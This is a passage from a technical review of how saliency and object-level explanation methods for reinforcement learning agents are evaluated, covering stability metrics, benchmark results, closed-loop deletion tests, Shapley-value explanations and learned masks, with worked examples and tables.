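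A fair test would detect the objects once, in the unaltered frame, then score them with the trained network and with each randomised one. It would compare the lists of object scores rather than the saliency images.

Such a test needs its own calibration, because short lists often have similar orders by chance. Two unrelated rankings of three objects have an average correlation of 0.67, ignoring sign. With 150 objects, as in a full MsPacman maze, chance correlations would rarely exceed 0.2. Shuffling the object scores in each frame would show how much similarity to expect by chance.

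Object saliency would probably pass this test because it uses the same formula as occlusion, and that formula also fixed the blur-based score. Randomising the output layer should therefore change the scores of most objects. Objects that don't affect the output of the earlier layers would correctly keep a score of zero.

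## Does a map stay the same when the input barely changes?

A stability test changes the screen very slightly, such as making some pixels one shade brighter, whereas a weight randomisation test changes the network. If the agent still makes the same move for the same reasons, its saliency map should hardly change.

Sundar's thesis describes object saliency as more robust than competing methods, but nobody seems to have measured how stable object maps are. The closest evidence is Sundar's comparison, by eye, of a few maps of frames with and without noise. Later benchmarks have measured the stability of other methods, but their formula would work badly on object maps.

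### Three things called robustness

The stability of a saliency map is one of three things that researchers call robustness. A metric is robust if it ranks the methods in the same order when someone repeats the evaluation under slightly different conditions. An agent is robust if it keeps playing well when someone adds noise to its screen. None of these implies another. For example, an agent could keep playing well under noise that completely rearranges its gradient map.

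Sundar bases the claim of robustness on the AOPC comparison, which does not measure how much a map changes when the input changes slightly. The comparison is also weak evidence for the other two kinds of robustness, because it tests all five methods on only one agent and one episode.

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) use "stability" in another sense in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*. They ask whether a method that draws random samples, such as LIME, ranks the features in the same order when it runs again on the same input. They run each method 50 times and measure how far apart the distributions of two features' scores are, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap. If LIME's scores average 2 for a pellet and 1 for a cherry, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, the distance is 0.81. Object saliency has no random step, so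 it would return the same scores every time, but this doesn't show how it responds to a changed screen.

A stable map doesn't show that the network relies on sensible evidence. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) makes this criticism of training methods that keep explanations steady under attack.

### Sundar's frames with adversarial noise

Sundar lists detecting adversarial noise as one merit of object saliency. The evidence is one frame of Freeway, in which the player guides a chicken across a busy road, and one of Space Invaders, in which the player shoots at rows of aliens. For each frame, the thesis shows an object map and a gradient map, with and without noise that people can't see.

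The object maps changed visibly. The gradient maps changed too, but Sundar found them so hard to interpret that a viewer could not easily tell which frame contained noise. Sundar suggests that a person or a simple classifier could learn to spot the noise from object maps, but didn't train one or measure how much the maps changed.

This seems to conflict with the claim that object saliency is robust. If an invisible change to the screen visibly changes the map, the map is unstable in the usual sense. The change in the map is a merit only if the noise also changed the agent's action. Elsewhere in the thesis, Sundar shows a Freeway frame in which noise switches the action from up to down, but the thesis doesn't give the actions for the frames in the map comparison.

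If the action did switch, some of the change in the map may come from the formula, which scores objects for whichever action the agent chooses. Suppose the Q-value is 10 for up and 9.9 for down, and a car lowers up's Q-value by 3 without affecting down's, so the car's score is −3. Noise then reduces up's Q-value to 9.8 and changes nothing else. The agent now chooses down, and the car's score becomes 0, even though the car affects both Q-values as before. Making both maps for the same action would avoid this.

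When Sundar set a tight limit, the noise lay only on objects, so painting a car in the background colour would also remove the noise on it and undo part of the attack. The score would then measure the effect of removing both the car and the noise. Gradient maps would not have this problem because they don't involve removing anything. The noise may also have changed the outlines that the object finder drew. The thesis doesn't separate these causes, so a visible difference between two object maps may have little to do with how the network uses the objects.

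### When should a faithful map change?

In *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) argue that an explanation should change when the model's behaviour changes. A faithful map will usually have to change if noise makes the agent go down instead of up, and should usually stay the same if the agent still goes up.

A map can reasonably change between similar frames even when the agent makes the same move, because its reason for the move can change. It might go left to reach a pellet in one frame and to escape a ghost in the next. Agarwal and colleagues give an example in which they slightly altered an input to a small classifier. The predicted class was the same for every altered copy, but the network's internal activity for some copies resembled its activity for the other class.

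Gradient maps can also change drastically when the output hardly does. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes attacks that do this to several gradient methods, including Grad-CAM, by exploiting the way ReLUs switch on and off. A one-pixel example shows why it is possible. Suppose a pixel with brightness x adds

max(0, 100(x − 0.5))

to a Q-value. Raising x from 0.499 to 0.501 adds only 0.1 to the Q-value, but the slope jumps from 0 to 100. A score based on painting the pixel black would go from 0 to 0.1.

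The same reasoning gives a limit for object saliency. Let s* be the state with noise and s*ₒ the same state without the object. If the action and the object's outline stay the same, then

|w(s*) − w(s)| ≤ |Q(s*, a) − Q(s, a)| + |Q(s*ₒ, a) − Q(sₒ, a)|

The score can't change by more than the combined change in the two Q-values. This doesn't guarantee a stable map, because noise that barely changes the Q-value for the complete frame might greatly change the Q-value for the frame with the object removed. This can happen even when the agent's action stays the same.

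### Relative input stability

Agarwal and colleagues built on a 2018 measure by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, which divides the change in the explanation by the change in the input. Different methods produce scores on very different scales, so Agarwal and colleagues used relative changes instead:

RIS = max ‖(e − e′)/e‖ / max(‖(x − x′)/x‖, ε)

x is the original input, x′ is a slightly altered copy, and e and e′ are their explanations. The divisions inside the double bars apply to each score and each pixel separately, and the bars combine the results into one number, for example the square root of the sum of their squares. The small constant ε prevents division by zero when the input hardly changes. The first maximum is over all altered copies for which the model predicts the same class as for x. A higher value means a less stable explanation, despite the name "relative input stability".

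Suppose a tiny image has four pixels with a brightness of 100, and noise raises each to 101. The relative change in the input is √(4 × 0.01²) = 0.02. The scores for three objects change as follows:

| Object | Score before | Score after | Size of relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pellet | 2 | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| Ghost | −1.5 | −1.35 | 0.1 |
| Spare life | 0.01 | 0.05 | 4 |

With only the pellet and the ghost, the change in the explanation is √(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.14, and dividing by 0.02 gives about 7. Including the spare life raises the result to about 200, even though the spare life's score changed by only 0.04, less than either of the others. If the spare life's first score had been zero, the result would be undefined.

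Pixels have the same problem. Raising a pixel's brightness from 1 to 2 counts as a 100% change, while raising it from 100 to 101 counts as 1%. On a mostly dark screen, background noise would therefore make the input change look large and the map look stable. A black pixel has a brightness of zero, so its relative change is undefined, and the constant ε doesn't solve this.

Taking the maximum also means that a single altered copy determines the result. If 49 copies give a ratio of 7 and one gives 200, the result is 200.

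Agarwal and colleagues also proposed two variants that divide the change in the explanation by the change in the network's internal activity or in its outputs. They tested seven methods on data about credit, bail and income, with 50 altered copies of each of 100 inputs. SmoothGrad gave the most stable explanations under these two variants. For an agent, the Q-values could replace the outputs, so a change in the map would count for less if the Q-values also changed a lot.

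### XRL-Bench

*XRL-Bench* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applied relative input stability to agents in six games. Four of the agents receive a list of numbers as input and play Lunar Lander, Cart Pole, Flappy Bird and Dunk City Dynasty, a commercial basketball game from NetEase, where Xiong and colleagues work. The other two play Breakout and Pong from images.

The benchmark includes SARFA and the blur-based score, but not object saliency. It includes LIME only for the games whose input is a list of numbers. It also includes integrated gradients, which adds up the gradients along a path from a reference input to the real one. The remaining methods are three versions of SHAP, which divides the output among the features according to their average contribution in different combinations. DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP work on the agent's network, while TabularSHAP, which Xiong and colleagues developed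 themselves, trains a set of decision trees to imitate the agent and then explains the trees.

Four measures test fidelity. AIM replaces the most important features with zeros and measures how often the agent still chooses the same action. AUM does the same with the least important features. A good map should have a low AIM and a high AUM. PGI and PGU add slight noise to the most and least important features, respectively, and measure how much the output changes, so a good map has a high PGI and a low PGU. Xiong and colleagues repeat each measurement for different numbers of features and take the area under the resulting curve.

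The table gives the results for the two games with images. The last column is relative input stability, where lower is better.

| Game and method | AIM | AUM | PGI | PGU | RIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, DeepSHAP | 0.162 | 0.630 | 1.748 | 0.347 | 0.375 |
| Breakout, GradientSHAP | 0.260 | 0.655 | 1.755 | 0.384 | 0.659 |
| Breakout, integrated gradients | 0.292 | 0.652 | 1.812 | 0.364 | 0.109 |
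| Breakout, SARFA | 0.253 | 0.270 | 1.225 | 0.991 | 0.653 |
| Breakout, blur-based score | 0.258 | 0.387 | 1.370 | 0.621 | 0.649 |
| Pong, DeepSHAP | 0.111 | 0.160 | 2.271 | 0.699 | 0.044 |
| Pong, GradientSHAP | 0.114 | 0.153 | 2.453 | 1.164 | 5.490 |
| Pong, integrated gradients | 0.128 | 0.169 | 2.213 | 0.770 | 0.758 |
| Pong, SARFA | 0.147 | 0.148 | 2.375 | 1.500 | 2.291 |
| Pong, blur-based score | 0.148 | 0.150 | 2.346 | 1.077 | 3.570 |

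A method that gives stable maps doesn't always give faithful ones. In Breakout, integrated gradients gave the most stable maps but had the worst fidelity as measured by AIM. In Pong, GradientSHAP gave the least stable maps but had the best fidelity as measured by PGI.

Xiong and colleagues conclude that gradient-based methods are more stable and that perturbation methods perform poorly, but the evidence is mixed. DeepSHAP was the most stable method in three of the six games, and integrated gradients in two. But SARFA, a perturbation method, was more stable than GradientSHAP in four of the six, and in Dunk City Dynasty it ranked second, behind TabularSHAP. The results have no error bars, and some of the differences are tiny, such as 0.653 against 0.659 in Breakout.

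The formula for relative input stability also puts the blur-based score at a disadvantage, because the score squares the changes it measures. If the change in an output grows by 10%, from 1 to 1.1, its square grows by 21%, from 1 to 1.21. Object saliency doesn't square anything, so the result for the blur-based score may not apply to it.

The formula printed in *XRL-Bench* omits the condition that the agent's action must stay the same. If the software omits it too, a method could get a bad score because its map changed when the action did, even though a faithful map should change in that case.

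The fidelity tests are also biased. Xiong and colleagues ranked the features both by score and by the score's absolute value, and kept the better result. SARFA and the blur-based score produce only positive values in this benchmark, so their two rankings are identical and they gain nothing from the choice. PGI and PGU also use slight noise, which resembles the tiny changes that gradients describe.

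TabularSHAP had the best result in seven of the eight AIM and AUM comparisons on the games whose input is a list of numbers. It ranked less consistently on stability, coming first in Dunk City Dynasty but fourth of seven in Cart Pole and fifth in Flappy Bird. Since it explains a model that imitates the agent, its scores could also stay the same when the agent's reasons change, if the model doesn't capture that change.

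### Attacks that move the saliency

In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) mainly study the robustness of agents. On 20 simulated control tasks, they attacked four agents from the Dreamer family, which learn a model of their surroundings and plan with it. Faint noise designed to disrupt an agent did much more damage than random noise. Stability tests that use random noise can likewise miss the small changes that would affect a map most.

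They also made occlusion maps for one frame of a task in which a simulated arm has to reach a target. After scaling each map so its scores sum to 1, they calculated three measures. The target ratio is the share of saliency inside the target region, the centre distance is the distance from the saliency's centre of mass to the target, and entropy measures how widely the saliency is spread. The table compares the original frame with the average over five attacks.

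| Agent | Target ratio | Centre distance | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2-Dreamer | 3.0% → 1.8% | 12.2 → 14.1 | 0.980 → 0.981 |
| Dreamer | 3.4% → 2.1% | 15.3 → 14.3 | 0.979 → 0.978 |
| Dreamer-InfoNCE | 3.5% → 2.5% | 14.6 → 13.4 | 0.982 → 0.987 |
| Dreamer-Pro | 3.7% → 2.8% | 10.9 → 13.7 | 0.986 → 0.989 |

The attacks reduced the target's saliency for all four agents, but there is little evidence that they spread saliency more widely. Entropy rose slightly for three agents and fell for one. The entropy values are so close to 1 that they are probably fractions of the maximum, which would mean saliency was already spread over almost the whole image before the attack.

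Zhang and colleagues treat these findings only as complementary evidence because the results come from a single frame. The measures also assume that a good map should concentrate on the target, which is a human expectation about the task. Since the attacks are meant to disrupt the agent, a change in the map may accurately reflect a change in the agent rather than a fault in the method.

The automatic measures in *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) don't test whether its SHAP scores are right, or whether they would stay the same if the screen changed slightly. *ReShap* calculates these scores for agents that play games including MsPacman, and trains simpler models to imitate the agents. It then measures how often each imitation chooses the agent's action and how much reward it earns. In MsPacman, decision trees earned almost exactly as much reward as two of the agents. A third agent repeated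 one action throughout, so every imitation matched it trivially.

### How to test object maps

We can only infer how to measure the stability of object maps by looking at how the method works. The main difficulty is that a small change to the input may affect the object finder more than the agent.

Suppose two ghosts touch in a greyscale image. Each has 60 pixels of a single shade, and the two shades differ by 6. With Sundar's settings, the segmentation algorithm merges them only if the difference is below 300/60 = 5, so it keeps them apart. If noise makes a pixel on the edge of the darker ghost one shade brighter and the adjacent pixel on the lighter ghost one shade darker, those two pixels differ by 4, and the algorithm merges the ghosts into one object.

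If the ghosts had scores of −1.5 and −0.1 and their effects add up, the merged object gets −1.6, so the less important ghost appears 16 times as influential as before. Noise can also make an object disappear. A five-pixel bullet is only just large enough for Sundar's finder to keep, so it would lose its score if the algorithm assigned one of its pixels to the background. Template matching avoids this kind of merging, but noise could make it miss an object that only just matches.

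A test could separate the finder's effect from the agent's as follows:

1. Find the objects in the original state and score them for the action the agent chose.
2. Add faint noise to all four frames, and continue only if the agent still chooses that action.
3. Score the same outlines in the noisy state.
4. Run the object finder again on the noisy state, and score the objects it finds there.

The difference between the scores from steps 1 and 3 shows how much the network's response changed. The difference between the scores from steps 3 and 4 shows how much the finder adds. The number of objects that the finder merged, split or lost would be worth reporting separately. In states where the action changes, the experimenter could still compare maps for the original action, but shouldn't count a difference as a failure.

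Dividing each change by the largest score in the original map would avoid the problem with scores near zero. In the earlier example, the changes for the pellet, the ghost and the spare life would be 10%, 7.5% and 2%. The test should also average the changes instead of adding up their squares, because the sum grows with the number of scores. If every score changes by 10%, the square root of the sum is 0.71 for 50 objects but 8.4 for the 7,056 pixels of a game frame, so a pixel map would look 12 times less stable.

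If the object outlines are kept fixed, object maps would probably be fairly stable as long as the agent's Q-values are stable both with and without the objects. The maps would probably be less stable if the object finder runs again on the changed input, especially in games with small or touching objects.

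## Does hiding what a map highlights change how the agent plays?

Most deletion, insertion and stability tests change a single state and measure the network's output. They don't continue the game from that state, so they can't show whether the change would have affected how the agent plays.

Hiding a region can change the agent's output without changing its action, as covering the score display did in the earlier three-action example. It can also change the action without changing the final score. If two corridors of equal length lead to the same row of pellets, hiding one pellet may send the agent down the other corridor, where it collects as many points.

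One-frame tests can also underrate a region. A ghost might change the agent's action in only one frame out of a hundred, which hardly affects an average over frames. But the agent may have to turn around in that frame, and it loses a life if it misses the ghost.

### Letting the agent play on

In a *closed-loop test*, such as Helmboldt's on Breakout, the agent keeps playing while the experimenter hides the parts of every frame ranked highest in the saliency map. The test measures the agent's score in the game instead of a single output.

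Researchers often turn the result into a fidelity score, which Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define as the difference in the agent's performance before and after perturbing a fixed number of pixels or states:

F = G − Gₖ

G is the agent's average score with complete frames, and Gₖ is its average score with the k highest-ranked pixels hidden. Cheng and colleagues also describe the reverse test, in which hiding the parts that the explanation marks as unimportant should barely affect performance.

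Suppose an agent averages 2,000 points, but only 500 when the 5% of pixels that the map ranks highest are hidden. The fidelity score is the difference, 1,500. If hiding a random 5% already lowers the average by 1,400 points, the map's choice of pixels accounts for only 100 points of the drop.

### Action, return and estimate

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) separately explains an agent's action, the return it can actually expect, and an estimate of that return. For each, it scores the features of a state using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together.

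Imagine revealing the features one at a time in a random order. The Shapley value of feature i is the average change when it appears:

φᵢ = E[v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

C is the set of features revealed before i, and the average is over all possible orders of revealing the features. The function v gives the probability of the action, the return or the estimate when only the features in C are known. Beechey and colleagues handle the hidden features by averaging over the states the agent normally visits that match the known features.

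In their example, a car follows road signs. At the first junction, the sign points right and gives the distance as 10 miles, and the car turns right. At the second, the sign points left and gives 2 miles, and the car turns left and arrives. Each turn loses 1 point and arriving earns 10, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. The car could also reach the destination by turning left at the first junction, on an equally long route, but turning right at the second would take it off the map.

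With neither feature known, the car could be at either junction, so it turns right with probability 0.5. At the first junction, knowing either the arrow or the distance raises this probability to 1. Revealing the arrow first adds 0.5 and revealing it second adds nothing, so its average contribution is 0.25. The return is 8 whichever way the car turns, so the arrow scores 0 for the return. The estimate is 8.5 with neither feature known and 8 once either is known, so the arrow scores −0.25 for the estimate.

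| Score of the arrow | Action taken | Return | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First junction | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Second junction | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.25 |

At the second junction, the arrow strongly affects the return because a random turn there brings an average of only 4. The three scores also differed in Taxi, a gridworld where a cab picks up and delivers a passenger. In one state, the cab's x and y coordinates influenced its action to a similar degree, but the x coordinate contributed more to the return, and the y coordinate lowered the estimate.

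Sometimes a feature affects the return but not the estimate. In noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, a perfect player always draws, so the estimate is zero in every state and no square affects it. But when the opponent has two marks in a row, the agent loses unless it blocks them, and the squares holding those marks get the highest scores for the return.

Object saliency is calculated by subtracting Q-values, which are the network's estimates of return, while a closed-loop test measures the return the agent actually gets. An object map could therefore describe the Q-values correctly and still do badly in a closed-loop test.

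The Shapley scores can give credit to features the agent doesn't use. The car follows only the arrow, but the distance gets the same score for the action, 0.25, because it identifies the junction equally well. Beechey and colleagues mention an alternative that fills in the hidden features without regard to the known ones. It gives unused features a score of zero, but it can create impossible states, such as a sign that points right at 2 miles.

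Their score for the return also differs from an ordinary closed-loop test because it hides features only in the state under study, which isolates that state's effect. Calculating the score exactly requires evaluating every combination of features. Their largest example is a game of Minesweeper with 16 squares and about 175,000 states, which they describe as the feasible limit. A MsPacman frame with 50 objects has about 10¹⁵ combinations. They outline how sampling could approximate the scores, but don't test it.

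### Training new agents on masked frames

Shi, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a second network, SSINet, to draw masks for an agent that had finished learning. As in the optimised mask, m is 0 for a hidden pixel and 1 for a visible one. Using 50,000 states from the agent's own play, SSINet minimises the sum of

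½‖π(m ⊙ s) − π(s)‖² + α‖m‖₁

where π is the output of the agent's policy. The first term is small if the agent acts the same on the masked frame, and the second is small if the mask reveals little. Hidden pixels turn black, which caused trouble in Tennis, where an important object is black anyway. Shi and colleagues had to brighten the whole frame slightly first.

Shi and colleagues then ran a closed-loop test, in which the original agent played on masked frames. In Duckietown, a driving simulator, the agent's average return over 15 episodes per road layout was higher with the masks than without them on nine of ten layouts. They conclude that the masks keep the relevant information and filter out the rest.

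But if the agent had ignored the background, hiding it would have made no difference. Unless the improvement is due to chance, the background affected the agent and made it drive worse. Shi and colleagues describe grass and a lake distracting the agent on unfamiliar roads. The masks may therefore show what the agent should use and leave out some of what it does use.

In another experiment, they varied α to make different masks for the same driving agent. They marked the lane lines by hand and measured what share of the lines each mask left visible and what share of the background it hid. The product of these two shares explained 50% to 76% of the variation in return on four layouts. The share of background hidden explained less than 9% on its own, so hiding the background isn't enough if the mask also hides the lines.

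To compare SSINet with other methods, Shi and colleagues instead trained new agents that could see only the pixels inside a given mask. The table gives the average returns over five training runs.

| Game | SSINet masks | Blur-based masks | Gradient masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enduro | 2,755 | 1,741 | 820 |
| Seaquest | 2,357 | 1,830 | 836 |
| Space Invaders | 740 | 563 | 298 |

This comparison tests whether a mask contains enough information to learn the game, not whether it shows what the original agent used. Suppose the original agent in Seaquest, a submarine game, ignores its oxygen gauge, but a mask wrongly includes it. A new agent could learn to watch the gauge and score more points, so the error would improve the mask's result. If a mask leaves out an object that the original agent relied on, the new agent might learn to play without it.

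A mask could also reveal the original agent's decisions. If its bright area moves left whenever the original agent chooses to go left, a new agent could learn to follow the bright area. Shi and colleagues' table has no results for complete frames or random masks, so it doesn't show how much information any of the masks lose. A clear advantage of the design is that the new agents are used to masked frames.

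### Masks that reproduce the action

VisionMask, the method in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, also learns to draw masks, but draws a separate one for each action. During training, the mask for the chosen action should lead the agent to that action, and the masks for the other actions should lead the agent away from it. If the agent sees only what a mask leaves out, it should have no preference among actions. Another term in the training loss keeps the masks small.

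The test fades everything outside the mask into a background colour and measures how often the agent still chooses the same action. The table gives the percentages. Explainer is another learned mask, designed for image classifiers.

| Method | Super Mario Bros | Enduro | Seaquest | MsPacman | VizDoom | Highway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 78.7 | 88.1 | 90.1 | 84.5 | 72.1 | 77.8 |
| RISE | 80.5 | 90.3 | 92.0 | 92.6 | 83.8 | 82.5 |
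| Blur-based score | 16.9 | 27.4 | 44.6 | 46.1 | 75.2 | 92.7 |
| SARFA | 16.9 | 27.9 | 44.8 | 42.4 | 76.1 | 97.6 |
| Explainer | 92.2 | 90.2 | 95.3 | 97.6 | 84.2 | 95.0 |
| VisionMask | 95.9 | 98.7 | 99.6 | 98.7 | 87.8 | 98.1 |

VisionMask came first in all six environments, but it was trained to do almost exactly what this test measures, while the four perturbation methods had no such training. Simple memorisation doesn't explain its result, because the test frames were separate from the training frames.

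The test also favours maps that hide very little. With RISE's maps, the agent chose the same action in 92.6% of MsPacman frames, but those maps had a sparseness of only 0.59%. Sparseness is zero when every pixel has the same score and approaches 100% when a few pixels hold all of the total score. A nearly uniform map fades the whole frame by about the same amount and leaves every ghost and pellet visible.

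SARFA's maps reproduced the action in only 42.4% of MsPacman frames, the lowest share of any method, but they came second in the paper's one-frame deletion test, with an area under the deletion curve of 18.8% compared with 17.0% for VisionMask (lower is better). SARFA may find only some of the regions the agent needs for its choice, so removing them changes the action but showing only them isn't enough to reproduce it.

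Even 98.7% agreement on single frames doesn't guarantee similar play. If disagreements were independent, the chance of 100 identical moves in a row would be 0.987¹⁰⁰, or about 27%. After the first different move, the agent may also reach states that were not in the test set. A wrong turn makes almost no difference in an empty corridor but loses a life beside a ghost.

The paper also has three examples in which removing something the mask highlighted changed the agent's action. The Mario agent was moving left to avoid a piranha plant, and without the plant it jumped right. This is close to what object saliency does, but three examples are too few to show how often removal changes the action, and the game didn't continue after the removal.

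### Rerunning a robot's task

*IMPACT-VLA* (Kim and Park, 2026) provides the most direct comparison between immediate effects and effects on final success. It tested OpenVLA-OFT, a policy that controls a simulated robot arm, on 30 tasks. Kim and Park don't describe the policy's training, but they cite a paper on fine-tuning such policies. Fine-tuning in robotics usually means imitating recorded demonstrations, so unlike the Atari agents, this policy probably didn't learn from rewards.

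The policy has four inputs: a fixed camera, a camera on the wrist, readings of the arm's position and a written instruction. Kim and Park divided a successful run of each task into three to six phases, split where the robot's movements changed. They treated each input in each phase as one unit, so a task with five phases has 20 units. To hide a unit, they replaced the input during that phase with an average image, an average reading or an empty instruction. They then reran the task from the same starting point, recorded whether the robot succeeded, and calculated Shapley values from many such runs.

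They tested the resulting ranking in closed loop by hiding the top one to five units (deletion) and, separately, by hiding everything except those units (insertion). The table gives the area under the curve for each test. Deletion measures the success lost and insertion measures the success regained, so higher is better for both.

| How the units were ranked | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
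| Shapley values over the whole task | 0.810 | 0.104 |
| Shapley values within each phase | 0.796 | 0.082 |
| Success lost when one unit is hidden | 0.780 | 0.017 |
| Immediate change in the robot's action | 0.670 | 0.030 |
| Random order | 0.278 | 0.005 |

Ranking the units by their immediate effect on the action did clearly worse on both tests than ranking them by Shapley value. It was still much better than a random order on deletion, where it achieved about three quarters of the Shapley ranking's advantage over random, but it achieved only about a quarter on insertion. These one-frame effects may therefore be a fair guide to which units the policy needs, but a poor guide to which are enough for it to succeed.

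The comparison is somewhat circular because Kim and Park calculated the Shapley values by hiding units and measuring success, which is also how the test works. Object saliency had a similar advantage in Sundar's deletion test.

Hiding one unit at a time is the closest scheme to object saliency, although it measures success instead of a Q-value. It did about as well as the Shapley values on deletion but much worse on insertion. Inputs that can substitute for each other, like the two power pellets, would produce this pattern. Kim and Park found some evidence of such overlap. When they retested 38 pairs of units that seemed to overlap, having both units raised the success rate by an average of 0.066 less than the sum of their separate effects.

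A change in the robot's movements also didn't always mean failure. In some overlapping pairs, losing the earlier input had pushed the arm off its original path. In 62.5% of those pairs, averaged over tasks, the later input helped the robot succeed without bringing the arm back to that path. A test that counted every departure from the original movements as damage would misjudge these runs.

### Episodes, errors and unfamiliar frames

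Closed-loop tests need many runs. Kim and Park's method uses 128 random orders, so a task with N units takes 128 × (N + 1) runs, or 2,688 for a task with five phases. Testing one way of hiding the inputs on all 30 tasks takes about 78,000 runs, and Kim and Park tested four ways.

Testing an agent on whole games takes many episodes because scores vary so much between them. If the standard deviation is 400 points, measuring the score difference between two maps with a standard error of 25 points takes about 500 episodes per map. Every move also needs a new map. An object map for a maze with 150 objects would take roughly a quarter of a second on Huber and colleagues' machine, so 500 episodes of 1,000 moves would take about 35 hours for a single deletion level.

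Errors also compound. If hiding the ball ends every game of Breakout within seconds, the test can't show whether the map ranked the remaining objects correctly. An early mistake may also take the agent to an easier or harder part of the game, so the final score depends partly on where it ended up. Kim and Park start every run from the same position, which reduces this variation at the beginning but can't prevent it later.

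The agent may also play badly because the altered frames look strange. Kim and Park repeated their attribution with grey images, blur and noise, and the rankings from the four fills had correlations between 0.73 and 0.82. The order of the units was therefore fairly stable, though they accept that unfamiliar inputs may partly explain the sizes of the scores. Shi and colleagues trained new agents on masked frames, which removes the unfamiliarity but no longer tests the original agent. A comparison with random deletions, which Helmboldt's test lacked, still tests the original agent.

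### No closed-loop result for object saliency

None of these studies reports a closed-loop test of object-level saliency, though Helmboldt's test of LIME on Breakout comes closest. Shi and colleagues compared SSINet with gradient maps and the blur-based score. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* cites the 2018 paper on object saliency but leaves the method out of its comparison, and Kim and Park score whole inputs rather than parts of an image.

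Removing objects may suit closed-loop testing better than adding black patches. In MsPacman, pellets disappear when the player eats them, so a frame with a pellet removed resembles those the agent sees in normal play. A frame without the player's figure is unfamiliar, however, and removing that figure would probably ruin the agent's play regardless of how accurate the rest of the map is.

The objects would also need to stay hidden from one frame to the next. If the experimenter removed the three highest-ranked objects in every frame, a ghost whose rank alternated between third and fourth would flicker on and off. Since the agent receives four frames at once, it might react to the flicker. Tracking each object and keeping it hidden for several frames would avoid this, but the test would then measure the map's average ranking over those frames.

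## Can the game supply a right answer to check a map against?

The tests so far compare a map with the agent's outputs or its score in the game. A game also offers three sources of information that don't come from the agent, and researchers have used all of them to check saliency maps. The console's memory holds the position of every paddle and ghost, human players know which chess pieces matter for a good move, and a modified game lets an experimenter move an object and watch what the agent does.

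### The share of saliency on objects

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds up the saliency of all the pixels in each object. A program labels the objects using the console's memory for Atari games and the picture's colours for a custom Pong, which had three versions with different rewards. SmoothGrad and blur-based maps put more than 60% of their saliency on the background, like the gradient maps mentioned earlier. LRP maps put less there, which the study gives as a reason for using LRP for its main results.

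A background share of 60% is still far from random. If objects cover 5% of the frame, a uniform map puts 95% of its saliency on the background. A map that puts only 60% there gives the average object pixel about 13 times as much saliency as the average background pixel.

Coarse maps also lose points for imprecision. Suppose a ball covers four pixels and a map marks everything within five pixels of its centre. That disc has about 79 pixels, so about 95% of the saliency falls on the background, even if only the ball affects the agent. Object size also affects saliency. When the experimenters doubled the size of the ball, LRP gave it much more relevance before training had begun.

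A high share of relevance on objects doesn't show that a method is faithful. LRP is a propagation method, and Sixt and colleagues found that several propagation methods failed the weight randomisation test. The LRP maps in the Pong study changed during training although the frames stayed the same, so they depended on the weights to some extent. But the agents may also have used parts of the background that LRP left out.

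Object-level saliency always gets a perfect result because it gives the background no score. An object map filled with random numbers would get the same result.

### Accuracy, AUC and F1

*Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2025) used a similar reference to compare agents instead of saliency methods. The agents control simulated bodies, such as a walking figure, and have to keep performing when a video replaces the familiar background. Sun and colleagues made gradient-based maps for each agent and measured how well the highlighted pixels matched the task-relevant ones.

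They used three measures. Accuracy is the share of pixels that the map classifies correctly as relevant or irrelevant. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen relevant pixel ranks above a randomly chosen irrelevant one. F1 combines precision P, the share of highlighted pixels that are relevant, with recall R, the share of relevant pixels that the map highlights:

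F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

Accuracy is a poor measure when few pixels are relevant. Suppose a frame has 1,000 pixels, of which 50 are relevant. A map that highlights 50 pixels and gets 25 of them right makes 50 errors, so its accuracy is 95%. A map that highlights nothing also makes 50 errors and has the same accuracy. F1 is 0.5 for the first map and 0 for the second.

The table gives the averages over five tasks with video backgrounds. SCPL is the training method that Sun and colleagues propose, and SVEA and SGQN are earlier methods.

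| Agent | AUC | F1 | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVEA | 0.833 | 0.462 | 467 |
| SGQN | 0.862 | 0.463 | 747 |
| SCPL | 0.908 | 0.566 | 853 |

SCPL has the best maps and the highest return, but SVEA and SGQN have almost the same F1 and very different returns. SCPL also had an advantage because its training uses gradient-based maps, penalising the agent if its Q-value changes when only the most salient pixels remain visible.

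Sun and colleagues attribute a low score to the agent, but someone comparing several maps of one agent would attribute it to the map. The score alone isn't enough to tell which is right, because saliency on the background may come from a distracted agent or from a bad saliency method.

### What suffices for play and what an agent uses

One way to try to settle this is to show that the background is unnecessary. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) trained agents on frames that show only the objects, a method they call OCCAM. One version keeps the objects' appearance, and another replaces each object with a plain white box. The table compares these agents with one that receives the complete greyscale frames. Each score is the average of the middle half of the results from three training runs with ten games each.

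| Game | Complete frames | Objects only | White boxes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MsPacman | 3,174 | 5,880 | 4,833 |
| Riverraid | 7,849 | 7,939 | 8,077 |
| Riverraid, changed river | 6,689 | 2,904 | 2,705 |
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Pong, lazy opponent | −4.4 | 20 | 11.3 |

In MsPacman, agents that never saw the maze walls scored higher than the agent with complete frames. This shows that an agent can learn to play without seeing the walls, but an agent that saw them during training may have learned to use them. Saliency on the walls is therefore not necessarily a mistake.

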